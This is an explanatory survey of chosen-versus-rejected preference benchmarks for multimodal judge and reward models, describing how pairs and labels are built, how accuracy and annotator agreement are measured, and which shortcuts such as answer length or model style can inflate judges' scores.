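# Chosen-versus-rejected preference benchmarks for multimodal models and the problems of judging with them

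## Preference pairs, judges and reward models

A preference benchmark for multimodal models tests how well a model can tell a better answer from a worse one. Each item has an image, a written prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model under test, called the judge, picks one of the answers, and its score is the share of items on which it picks the chosen one. Developers increasingly use judges in place of human raters, both to compare models and to supply the training signal, so they need to know how far to trust a judge. Most of the judges discussed here are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, and VLMs also wrote most of the answers. Much of the material is visual question answering (VQA), in which a model gives a written answer to a question about an image.

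An example in *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) pairs an image of a public restroom with the question of how many sinks and mirrors it contains. The chosen answer lists three sinks and three mirrors. The rejected answer lists two sinks and four mirrors, and adds sensor taps and a matching set of hand dryers. Three VLMs served as judges, Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all three picked the rejected answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that this answer had the right count and praised its extra details, which the question had not asked for.

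The judge never receives the chosen and rejected labels. Li and colleagues send it the image and a fixed template containing the question and the two answers, headed Answer 1 and Answer 2. The template also lists four criteria (accuracy with respect to the image, completeness, clarity and relevance), with instructions to give an explanation for each and finish with a line naming the better answer. Only that choice counts towards the score, so a judge that miscounts objects in the image still earns the point if it names the chosen answer.

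The order of the answers can matter too, because many judges favour one position regardless of which answer is in it, a tendency usually called position bias. Li and colleagues shuffle the order, run each judge five times on every pair and take the majority verdict. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, instead show each pair in both orders and count both verdicts. A judge that always picks the first answer is therefore right exactly once per pair and scores 50%.

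A judge's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the chosen answer. Benchmarks report it either as overall accuracy, calculated over all pairs, or as macro accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each category. The two can differ when categories are unequal in size. VL-RewardBench, for example, has 749 pairs on hallucination (the description of things that are not in the image), 318 on reasoning and 183 on general requests. A hypothetical judge that is right on 80% of the hallucination pairs and 50% of the rest, the rate expected from guessing, would have an overall accuracy of 68% but a macro accuracy of 60%. Li and colleagues recommend the macro figure because hallucination pairs make up about three fifths of their benchmark.

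### Answering, judging and training

An ordinary VQA test gives a VLM only the restroom photograph and the question, then compares its reply with the true count. MMBench and SEED-Bench, two widely used collections of short questions about images, work this way. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) call this the base task and distinguish it from the judgment task, in which the model receives two finished answers and has to predict which one was labeled better. They point out that existing VQA benchmarks measure how well a model answers but not how well it judges.

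Answering a question and judging two answers to it are overlapping abilities. A model that counts three sinks and three mirrors can judge the restroom pair by comparing each answer with its own count. But a judge can also get the pair right without counting the sinks, by noticing that there is no fourth mirror. And a model that would have counted correctly on its own may still choose the longer answer when it sees both. So neither score can substitute for the other, and how closely they correlate has to be measured.

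Preference datasets are used to train models and benchmarks to test them, but the two are easy to confuse because their items have the same form: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120,000 such pairs with human rankings to train models, then drew a small benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, from the same collection. Li and colleagues instead took 932 of their 1,250 benchmark pairs from five existing preference datasets. Reusing pairs is convenient, but if a developer trains a judge on one of those datasets without removing the benchmark's pairs, its training data may include the test items and their labels, and its accuracy would then partly measure memorization.

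From here on, "preference pair" means a prompt, its image and its two labelled answers, whether used for testing or training.

### Scalar reward models and generative judges

One of the two main designs for a judge is the scalar reward model, which reads the prompt and one answer and returns a number, the reward. It then scores the other answer the same way, and the answer with the higher reward wins. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction for text models, which replaces a language model's last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that produces a single number. The same method works for a VLM, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL-Reward as examples. Such a model can't have a position bias because it scores each answer separately, but it also can't give a reason for its scores.

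A generative judge is a VLM that writes its verdict in words. The three models that failed on the restroom pair were generative judges created only by prompting, but developers can also train a VLM specifically for judging. Yasunaga and colleagues focused on generative judges in their tests because anyone with access to a VLM can set one up in minutes, though their benchmark accepts either design.

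The two designs overlap somewhat. Some generative judges write a score for each answer separately instead of comparing the two, and the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained first writes a critique of an answer, then computes a number from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The literature often uses "reward model" for both designs, and Li and colleagues use the term "generative reward models". Below, "judge" means anything that can pick the better of two answers, and "scalar reward model" means only the design that gives each answer one number.

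What do the numbers mean? The standard reading comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a scalar reward model gives the three-sinks answer a reward of 1.2 and the two-sinks answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller would prefer the three-sinks answer. If the rewards were swapped, the chance would be 31%. Training on preference pairs adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

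The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 1.2 on the restroom question can't be compared with a reward of 1.2 on another question. The benchmark also ignores the size of that difference, so a gap of 0.1, which means a chance of about 52%, earns the same point as a gap of 8, which means near certainty.

### Selecting answers and training on preferences

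Developers usually want a judge to help improve another model, called the policy, rather than just to pick between two finished answers. They use its judgments to select among the policy's answers or to train the policy.

The simpler use is Best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the judge rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest rating. The policy doesn't change, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, describes the judge as a "reranker". A scalar reward model needs only N ratings, but a generative judge that compares answers two at a time needs some kind of tournament. Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 verdicts, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout takes only seven, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best answer. A larger N raises the winner's expected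 rating but takes more computation, a trade-off that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) states formally. It also gives a judge that favors detail more opportunities to choose wrongly. If the policy wrote eight answers about the restroom photograph, and one described two sinks, four mirrors and hand dryers, such a judge could well select that one even if some of those details were wrong.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to train a policy on preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a developer fits a scalar reward model to their choices, and the policy then writes new answers and is adjusted towards those that the reward model rates highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains, a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it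 learned from. The paper introduces a method, direct preference optimization (DPO), that needs no separate reward model. DPO starts from a set of preference pairs and a frozen copy of the policy, called the reference model. For each answer, it divides the probability under the policy by the probability under the reference, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and multiplies it by a constant β that controls how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference. This quantity replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the policy so that the formula gives the chosen answers a high probability of winning. If the policy has made a chosen answer twice as probable as it was and a rejected one half as probable, then with β = 0.1 the gap between the two is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, and the formula gives the chosen answer a 53% chance of winning. Further training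 widens the gap, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.

DPO still needs a label for which answer in each pair is the chosen one, and a judge can provide it instead of a person. Zhang and colleagues also used their reward model to give more weight in DPO to pairs whose two answers it rated far apart. A policy trained with DPO can also act as a judge. Its choice is the answer with the larger log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability. Lambert and colleagues scored many DPO-trained models this way, alongside ordinary scalar reward models.

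### The benchmarks since 2024

Benchmarks for judges of text and of images first appeared within weeks of each other. In February 2024 Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, gathered 4,414 prompts with images from 14 datasets and had VLMs judge the answers in three formats: scoring a single answer from 1 to 5, comparing two answers with ties allowed, and ranking several. Only the comparison resembles later preference benchmarks, and because it allows ties, a judge no longer has an even chance of guessing right. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, which covers only text, in March 2024. Until then, researchers had mostly tested reward models on data left over from earlier training runs, in which the labellers themselves often disagreed. RewardBench instead used prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer and, for many of the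 pairs, a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in the code. Later multimodal benchmarks largely copied this format.

VL-RewardBench brought the chosen-versus-rejected format to images in November 2024, with pairs selected for difficulty. Two more benchmarks followed in February 2025. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs in six areas, with long answers labelled by paid experts and short ones checked against existing answer keys. MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 items. Besides ordinary accuracy, it reports a stricter measure that gives a judge credit for a prompt only if it ranks every pair belonging to that prompt correctly. *DT2IT-MRM*, a paper on training multimodal reward models, still treated these three as the field's main benchmarks in April 2026. It gives slightly different sizes for two of them, 1,247 pairs for VL-RewardBench and 4,711 for the released part of Multimodal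 RewardBench. The latter figure is 500 pairs short of the full benchmark, which is exactly the size of its section on hateful memes, so that section was probably left out of the release.

Multimodal RewardBench 2, from December 2025, moved to models that produce images as well as text, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. The judge assesses generated images in three tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing and interleaved generation (answers that mix text and pictures). The fourth, multimodal reasoning, is the closest to VQA, although some answers contain sketches a model drew while working on the problem.

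Work in 2026 has examined aspects of judging that a single accuracy figure over pairs does not show. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) sort items by the skill a judge needs, such as resisting a longer answer or finding a faulty step in a chain of reasoning. Earlier benchmarks sorted items by the topic of the question. *You Only Judge Once* replaces pairs with sets of several answers to the same prompt, which the judge ranks. Its two benchmarks, one for images and one for video, are much closer to what Best-of-N selection requires.

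## Where the two answers and the label come from

To make a preference pair, benchmark builders need two answers to the same prompt and a reason to call one better. Ideally the answers would differ only in quality, but they often also differ in length, layout and tone, or one comes from a stronger model, or a person has edited one of them. If such a difference predicts the label often enough, a judge can score well by relying on it. How often it predicts the label depends mostly on how the builders obtained the answers and the label. They have used at least six methods, and most benchmarks mix several.

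### An answer key and an invented wrong answer

The easiest method starts from an ordinary VQA test, which already has a correct answer to every question, so the builders need only supply a wrong one. Yasunaga and colleagues made the 1,200 VQA pairs of Multimodal RewardBench this way, taking 400 questions each from MMBench, SEED-Bench and RealWorldQA. They used the correct option or number as the chosen answer and generated an incorrect one as the rejected answer. If a question asks how many bicycles stand outside a shop and the correct answer is four, the chosen answer would be "4" and the rejected answer might be "6".

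Answers like these share a format and contain no explanation, so their style tells a judge almost nothing about which is correct. But the wrong number in the rejected answer is invented, not a mistake a model actually made, and it may be easier to rule out than a real VLM error. The pairs are close to two-option versions of the original questions, which may help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each got 86% or 87% of them right, against about 72% for the benchmark as a whole.

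Sometimes the method ties the label to a particular word. For 508 pairs on social bias, Yasunaga and colleagues used PAIRS, a dataset of images of people, with questions such as whether the person shown is rich or poor. The chosen answer is always "unclear", because appearance can't settle the question, and the rejected answer is always a guess. Without looking at any image, a judge could get all 508 pairs right by always preferring "unclear", or all of them wrong by always preferring a definite answer. Scores ranged from 94.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro down to about 20% for the weakest models, far below the 50% expected from a weak judge with no preference for either kind of answer.

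Another 500 safety pairs come from Hateful Memes, a dataset that already records whether each meme is hateful. Each prompt is a meme and the question of whether it is mean, and the two answers are "yes" and "no". The dataset's license is restrictive, so Yasunaga and colleagues left these pairs out of the public release.

The benchmark's 582 coding pairs also rest on existing material. For 282 of them, the source dataset, EMMA-Coding, supplied both correct and incorrect Python code for charts. The other 300 ask for LaTeX code that reproduces a screenshot of an equation, a table or an algorithm. The chosen answer is the original code. A VLM wrote the rejected answer, which Yasunaga and colleagues used only if the picture it produced scored below 0.7 on a measure of similarity to the screenshot. A judge that could recognize VLM-written code could therefore get these 300 pairs right without looking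 at the image. There is little sign that judges did this, since the best one got 65% of the coding pairs right and several were close to 50%.

### A right and a wrong answer from one model

For questions that take several steps, Yasunaga and colleagues wanted both answers to contain written reasoning. They based 630 pairs on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-exam questions in 30 subjects, and 514 on MathVista, a set of math problems about images such as charts and geometric figures. In 300 of the MMMU-Pro pairs, a model has to read the question itself from the image.

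For each prompt, they picked one of six VLMs at random, told it to think step by step, and sampled ten answers. They compared the final answers with the key and dropped the prompt if all ten were right or all ten were wrong, which removed 20% of the prompts. From each remaining prompt, they took one right and one wrong answer. This favours questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of getting all ten samples right (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so most such prompts are dropped. If it answers correctly half the time, it almost never gets all ten right or all ten wrong.

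The answer key covers only the final answer, which a model can reach by luck. On a question with four options, blind guessing gives a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries. Three experts therefore read the reasoning behind each right answer, and Yasunaga and colleagues kept the pair only if a majority judged the reasoning sound. This second step removed 40% of the remaining samples, so out of every 100 prompts, about 80 passed the first step and 48 passed both.

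*DT2IT-MRM* points out that some builders of training data check only the final answer and ignore the steps before it. If their models produce lucky or badly argued answers at a rate similar to the one above, a large share of the chosen answers in those datasets contain faulty reasoning, and a reward model trained on them learns to score such reasoning highly.

Two answers from the same model tend to share its vocabulary and layout, so Yasunaga and colleagues took both from one model to focus the pairs on correctness. The answers still don't match perfectly, because experts checked only the chosen ones for errors and gaps in the argument. The rejected ones are wrong answers left as the model wrote them. A judge might therefore do fairly well just by preferring the more orderly argument. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since orderly reasoning is part of what the experts were selecting for,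 but a right verdict on such a pair doesn't show that the judge could solve the problem.

### Answers from different models

Open-ended requests usually have no answer key. For these, Yasunaga and colleagues used instructions from VisitBench, such as writing a fairy tale based on a painting, and asked for detailed descriptions of images from Nocaps. For each prompt, they collected one answer from each of two VLMs picked at random from their six. Three annotators then judged whether each answer was correct and which was better, or whether the two were about equal.

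If most annotators judged one answer correct and the other incorrect, the pair went into the general correctness category, which has 623 pairs. If most judged both correct or both incorrect, the majority's preference between them decided the label, and the pair went into the general preference category, which has 654. Yasunaga and colleagues excluded examples where the annotators split three ways on the comparison or mostly saw no difference.

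Here the two answers can differ in almost any way that the two models do. In one published example, the question is how many directions a car at a traffic light could take when it turns green. The chosen answer gives three, lists them, and points to the arrow sign that shows them, in about fifty words. The rejected answer gives two, in one fourteen-word sentence. The label is right, but a judge that always picked the longer or better organized answer would also have got this pair right, and a reader could not tell from its score how it had chosen.

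The problem is worse when the models differ in strength. The six VLMs included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also the much smaller Molmo-7B. When a strong model is paired with a weak one, its answer is usually better, so its habits of phrasing become correlated with the chosen label. *DT2IT-MRM* makes this criticism of MM-RLHF, the training collection behind MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The same few models answered every prompt in MM-RLHF.

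To build that collection, Zhang and colleagues started with more than 10 million samples, grouped the images into 100 clusters by visual similarity and sampled from every cluster. They ended up with about 30,000 prompts across images, video and safety. The answers to the image prompts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems, then ranked all the answers to each prompt and wrote down their reasons.

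Ranking four answers with no ties gives six pairs. The second-place answer is rejected in one of these pairs and chosen in two. When several answers were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one to serve as the better answer, and when several were equally good, they created a worse one by inserting errors. These additions produce usable pairs from prompts that would otherwise have none, but as a result a few pairs compare a person's writing with a model's, or an altered text with an unaltered one.

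For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues drew ten prompts at random from each of five categories (multiple-choice questions, long answers, short answers, safety and video) and turned the rankings into 170 pairs. The published figures suggest slightly fewer than the 50 prompts this would give. On the benchmark's stricter measure, which scores whole prompts, the safety scores are all multiples of one sixth, and the overall scores fit a total of 46. So there are probably only six safety prompts, and since ten of the 46 concern video, about 36 remain for still images.

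MR²Bench-Image, the image benchmark in *You Only Judge Once*, relies on rankings even more heavily. Its 240 prompts come from conversations that users of an online VLM playground had agreed to share, with 80 each for VQA, safety and visual reasoning. Eight models answered every prompt, and people ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The main test gives the judge four of the eight answers, picked at random, and scores it on finding the best one. The prompts are closer to ordinary use than exam questions. But the answering models range from GPT-5 to LLaVA-7B, a small model from an earlier generation, so recognizing the style of a recent large model is probably a useful shortcut here too.

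### Pairs from existing training data

Benchmark builders can reuse pairs that other researchers made for training instead of collecting answers themselves. Li and colleagues did this for about three quarters of VL-RewardBench. The labels in their five source datasets were produced in different ways, even though the pairs can look alike in the benchmark.

Three of the datasets concern hallucination. In POVID, the rejected answers are accurate image descriptions with errors added. A description might mention a dog that isn't in the picture, for instance. In RLAIF-V, AI models assessed how faithful each answer was to its image by dividing the task into smaller parts. People provided the labels in RLHF-V, and the paper's title calls them "correctional" feedback. The other two datasets cover general requests. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, chose between the answers in VLFeedback by following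 fixed templates, while WildVision's labels are votes from people who tried models in an online demo.

If a builder makes a pair by changing only a few words of a description, the two answers share their topic, tone and most of their wording, and the judge has to notice the one detail that doesn't fit the image. But the edit can leave traces. An inserted object may read oddly in its sentence, or the same kinds of objects may recur. *DT2IT-MRM* reports that reward models trained on injected errors learn the patterns that separate edited from original text, and then do poorly on unedited answers.

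Editing can also produce the chosen answer instead of the rejected one. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) describes pairs for multi-image prompts in which the rejected answer is a model's wrong answer and the chosen answer is a person's correction of it. These pairs have an advantage over those with injected errors because a model really made the mistakes. But the chosen answer is now always the edited one. A judge that favored text with signs of human editing would do well on these pairs and badly on pairs with injected errors, even if it never checked the answers against the images.

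Li and colleagues rechecked the existing labels. They began with 681 VLFeedback pairs that people had already verified, 6,484 English pairs from WildVision and everything in the three hallucination datasets. An automatic selection for difficulty left 3,785 pairs. Three of the researchers then read these and discarded a pair if the supposedly better answer was worse, if both answers were wrong, or if both were right and differed only in style. They also removed poor images and questions that required more than graduate-level knowledge. Two colleagues reviewed the remaining pairs, and about a quarter of the 3,785 were kept.

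For 895 of these pairs they recorded what the mistake was about. In 531, or 59%, it was about whether an object was in the image at all. Another 184 involved misrecognizing something, such as a scene, a face or written text. Only 69 concerned attributes such as color, and 60 concerned counting, like the miscounted sinks in the restroom example. This mix is partly due to the choice of sources, since three of the five were hallucination datasets.

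Developers still train judges on these datasets. *DT2IT-MRM* includes cleaned versions of POVID, RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and WildVision in its training set. These are four of the five datasets these pairs come from, so it had to remove overlapping items before testing.

### Draft labels from an AI model

The reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench are new. Li and colleagues took 1,568 questions from MMMU-Pro and 1,546 from MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems, using the versions that depend most on the figure. Both have answer keys but no preference pairs. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote answers with their reasoning, and Li and colleagues paired two answers only if they were about the same length. If l₁ and l₂ are the numbers of words, the rule was

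|l₁ − l₂| / min(l₁, l₂) < 0.1

so an answer of 100 words could be paired with one of up to 109. This left 1,204 candidate pairs.

GPT-4o then compared the answers in each pair and drafted a label with an explanation. Three of the researchers checked the drafts against the answer key. They discarded pairs in which both answers were wrong. If only one answer was right, they labeled it as chosen, and if both were right, they chose the one with more complete and logical reasoning. Two others did a final review, and 318 pairs remained, about a quarter of the candidates.

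The length rule removes one obvious difference between the two answers, but not the others, since the answers can still come from different models with different habits of layout and explanation. Across all of VL-RewardBench, including the reused pairs, Li and colleagues found that the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected answers is centred on zero. A judge that always picks the longer answer should therefore gain little overall, although length may still help or hurt it on particular pairs.

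The draft labels raise a separate worry because GPT-4o wrote some of the answers, drafted all the labels and was later tested as a judge. An answer key settles which answer is better when only one is correct, so the draft labels had the most room to influence reviewers when both answers were correct. GPT-4o got 70.5% of the reasoning pairs right, more than any other model tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 64.2%, even though it beat GPT-4o in both of the other categories. This could be because reviewers sometimes accepted GPT-4o's label in close cases, or because GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics and exam questions. The published scores can't distinguish these explanations.

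The reviewers had an answer key. *DT2IT-MRM* criticizes VLFeedback and several later training sets because the labelling model had none, and a model that can't solve a problem is poorly placed to judge which of two solutions is better. For the paper's own training data, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the correct answer and had it score the candidates twice, once together and once separately. They kept a pair only if both rounds ranked the answers in the same order.

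They also took all the candidates for a prompt from one model so that differences in style wouldn't affect the label. When every candidate scored badly, though, they showed a different model the correct answer and had it write a better candidate. They picked that model at random from several so that no single style would mark the better answer, but the chosen and rejected answers for those prompts still come from different models. Keeping style constant can make it harder to find a clear difference in quality, especially on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong.

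### Labelling answers first and pairing them later

For the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues had annotators judge answers one at a time, before the answers were paired. The prompts came from six existing benchmarks that test skills such as spatial reasoning, fine visual perception and comparing several images. The answers came from GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other recent models, along with two systems that could crop, draw on or generate images while working on a problem.

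The prompts had known correct answers, so Hu and colleagues could first select answers that were right and included some reasoning. Three annotators then checked the reasoning, and only answers whose reasoning all three judged sound could be chosen. In 324 of the 1,000 pairs, the rejected answer also reaches the right result, but all three annotators found major errors in its reasoning. In the other 676, it reaches a wrong result. No answer appears in more than one pair, unlike in MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

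Labelling answers separately keeps annotators from being swayed by a more impressive answer on the same screen and avoids the need to break ties. It also lets the builders choose which answers to pair. Hu and colleagues used this to control for whether an answer includes pictures. In 703 pairs, both answers are text only or both combine text with pictures. In the other 297, only one answer has pictures, and it is the chosen one in 144 and the rejected one in 153. A judge that always favours pictures would therefore get about half of these mixed pairs right, and comparing its results on the two groups would reveal the bias.

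The benchmark controls less for which model wrote the answers. Its paper reports that both answers come from the same model in 57.4% of pairs, but the scores imply a much lower share in the reasoning task. GPT-5 was right on 68.4% of same-model pairs, 70.8% of different-model pairs and 70.2% of all reasoning pairs. The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, so the share of same-model pairs is (70.8 − 70.2) / (70.8 − 68.4), or about 25%. The scores of the other leading judges give similar results. The 57.4% seems to describe the three tasks with generated images. In roughly three quarters of the reasoning pairs, the answers come from different models, so the judge can still benefit from telling one model's style from another's.

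### Who labels the pairs

The labellers also differ between benchmarks. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited through Surge AI, a company that supplies annotators, at $250 an hour. They hired people with college-level knowledge of each of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, as well as mathematicians and general annotators. Hu and colleagues used professional annotators from the same company for their three image-generation tasks, at $85 an hour. Li and colleagues used five unpaid volunteers, all graduate students who worked on vision-language models, who spent about 65 seconds on each pair. For MM-RLHF, more than 50 annotators worked for two months, while eight researchers in the field checked quality and sent poor work back. An image question with long answers took over eight minutes on average, partly because the annotators had to score and rank several answers and explain their decisions.

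These costs help explain why builders rely on answer keys. At $250 an hour, three experts who each spend five minutes on one solution cost $62.50, not counting the solutions they reject. In Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark, which they describe as expert-annotated, experts reviewed only the 2,421 general, knowledge and mathematics pairs. The labels of the other 2,790 come from existing keys or datasets, so more than half of the overall score reflects pairs that no expert reviewed for this benchmark.

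| Benchmark | Pairs | Prompt sources | Answer sources | Labellers | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse | Existing preference datasets; three commercial VLMs for reasoning | Original labels or GPT-4o drafts, with checks by five graduate students | General 183, hallucination 749, reasoning 318 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211, of which 4,711 released | VisitBench, Nocaps, MMMU-Pro, MathVista, EMMA-Coding, Image2Struct, PAIRS, Hateful Memes, RealWorldQA, SEED-Bench, MMBench | Six VLMs, answer keys, invented wrong answers, existing code | Paid experts for 2,421 pairs; existing keys and datasets for 2,790 | Correctness 623, preference 654, knowledge 630, reasoning 1,096, safety 1,008, VQA 1,200 |
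| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | The MM-RLHF training collection | Five VLMs, plus some answers that annotators wrote or altered | More than 50 annotators and eight researchers | Multiple choice, long answers, short answers, safety, video |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 1,000 per task, 4,000 in all | 21 existing and new tasks | 23 models and tool-using systems | Three annotators per pair, or per answer for reasoning | Text-to-image, image editing, interleaved generation, reasoning |

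The choice of labellers also limits which questions can enter a benchmark. Li and colleagues had to drop questions beyond their annotators' knowledge, while Yasunaga and colleagues could keep specialist questions in medicine or accounting because they had hired people who could follow the arguments. Both benchmarks took prompts from MMMU-Pro, but each kept only pairs that its annotators felt able to judge.

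## What counts as the better answer

The "chosen" label means different things in different parts of a benchmark. In most of Multimodal RewardBench, the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. In the general preference category, where both answers are correct or both are incorrect, the chosen answer is the one annotators preferred. In the social bias pairs, the chosen answer is the safer one, which declines to guess whether a stranger is rich or poor.

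Yasunaga and colleagues used the same prompt for every pair, so the judge isn't told which meaning of "better" applies. They asked which answer better follows the user's instructions and listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, without ranking them. One judge might put accuracy first and another might put detail first, and they could get quite different scores even though both followed the prompt.

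The three meanings can also conflict. Suppose someone photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible. One answer names the species correctly and says yes, while the other says that a photo isn't enough to tell and recommends asking an expert. The first is correct, the second is safer, and users might prefer either. The benchmark's safety pairs mostly avoid this conflict. "Unclear" is both the safer and the correct answer to the rich-or-poor question, and the pairs from Hateful Memes only test whether the judge can classify a meme. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would weigh caution against usefulness.

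### Hard cases

Yasunaga and colleagues asked annotators whether each answer contained major errors or omissions, so an answer could count as correct even if it included a minor false statement. They gave "this is a photo of a person" as an example of a caption too generic to pass. Suppose one caption for a photo reads "A brown dog on a beach", and another spends five sentences on the dog, the waves, the light and a red ball that is actually blue. If the annotators find the short caption too thin and forgive the color of the ball, the long caption wins. If they accept the short caption but consider the ball a serious mistake, the short one wins. If they pass both or fail both, the pair can only enter the general preference category, where annotators choose the caption they like better. The short caption would have a better chance in VL-RewardBench, where a single false detail decides many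 of the hallucination pairs.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat responses that reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped these responses, while Hu and colleagues used some of them as the rejected response in a pair. On those pairs, a judge that checks only the final answer can only guess. A VQA pair whose responses are just "C" and "D" has no reasoning to judge.

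Expert checks miss some bad reasoning. In one published example from Multimodal RewardBench, the task is to rank three compounds by acidity. The chosen answer matches the answer key, but it relies on the claim that two ester groups on the same carbon make a compound less acidic than two groups placed further apart. The usual rule in organic chemistry is the opposite, because two groups on one carbon can both stabilize the negative charge that remains when a hydrogen ion leaves. The rejected answer applies that rule correctly but gives the wrong order, probably because it misidentifies the compounds. Most of the experts who read the chosen answer passed it despite its apparently faulty argument.

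Li and colleagues discarded pairs of correct answers as ambiguous if they differed only in style. Yasunaga and colleagues kept such pairs if most annotators preferred the same answer. Their published example has two detailed captions of a bunch of carrots, and the chosen one is about 50% longer. That choice is reasonable because the prompt asked for as much description as possible, but someone who needed a caption for a shop listing might well have picked the other.

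### How far annotators agree

In the pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct, and all three agreed 61% of the time. Some flagged details that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to count only major errors and omissions, all three agreed 75% of the time. At least part of this gain probably came from making the task easier, since annotators no longer had to agree about small mistakes.

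Li and colleagues measured agreement on 100 pairs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 across pairs of annotators, with a mean of 0.70. If the annotators chose between two labels and used them equally often, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed on 85% of cases. The lowest kappa would then mean 78% agreement and the highest 95%.

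The figures for Multimodal RewardBench can be put on the same scale. When three people answer yes or no and split two to one, one of the three possible pairs of people still agrees. Unanimity of 75% therefore means that two annotators agreed about 83% of the time (0.75 + 0.25/3), up from 74% in the pilot. So the two benchmarks have similar agreement rates, although one used paid experts and the other relied on five graduate students who had worked out the guidelines together. The comparison is rough because the experts judged single answers while the students compared two, and because a figure of 85% from only 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 points.

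Agreement about which answer is better is harder to interpret. Yasunaga and colleagues report that "non-disagreement" on this question rose from 0.63 to 0.75. This probably means the share of examples on which no annotator preferred the first answer while another preferred the second. Three people answering at random would meet that standard 56% of the time. The term can't simply mean that the annotators avoided a three-way split between "first", "second" and "about equal", because random answers would avoid one 78% of the time. If the first reading is right, annotators preferred opposite answers on a quarter of the examples even after the instructions improved.

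### Agreement after disputed pairs are gone

Hu and colleagues report much higher agreement, 95.6%, for the three tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2 that involve generated images. Three annotators rated each of about 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues then removed pairs whose highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, whose average rating was close to the middle of the scale, or whose majority vote was a tie. They calculated the 95.6% on the remaining 3,000 pairs, about half, again excluding ties.

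Keeping only unanimous pairs is a sensible way to get clear labels, but agreement on those pairs isn't an independent measure of how well people can do the task. Suppose three annotators always agree on half of the pairs and vote at random on the other half because they have no preference. The filter keeps all of the clear pairs and, on average, a quarter of the random ones. Agreement on the remaining pairs is 100%, but a fifth of the labels are arbitrary. A new annotator would match all the clear labels and half of the arbitrary ones, for a score of about 90%.

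A second problem arises if researchers compare each annotator with the majority, because the annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. Three people flipping coins would each match their majority 75% of the time. A model judge has neither advantage, since it didn't help set the labels and nobody removed the pairs on which it disagreed with the annotators. Hu and colleagues contrast accuracies of 66–75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with more than 90% for humans. There may well be a real gap, but measuring it would require new annotators, who took no part in the selection, to label the retained pairs.

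Even a reliable binary label leaves out much of what the annotators reported. In Multimodal RewardBench, they could rate an answer as better or significantly better, but the benchmark records both as "chosen". A two-to-one vote also produces the same label as a unanimous one. A judge therefore loses as much credit for choosing wrongly between two nearly equal answers as for choosing an obviously worse one, and it cannot report a tie.

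### A newer judge that agrees less

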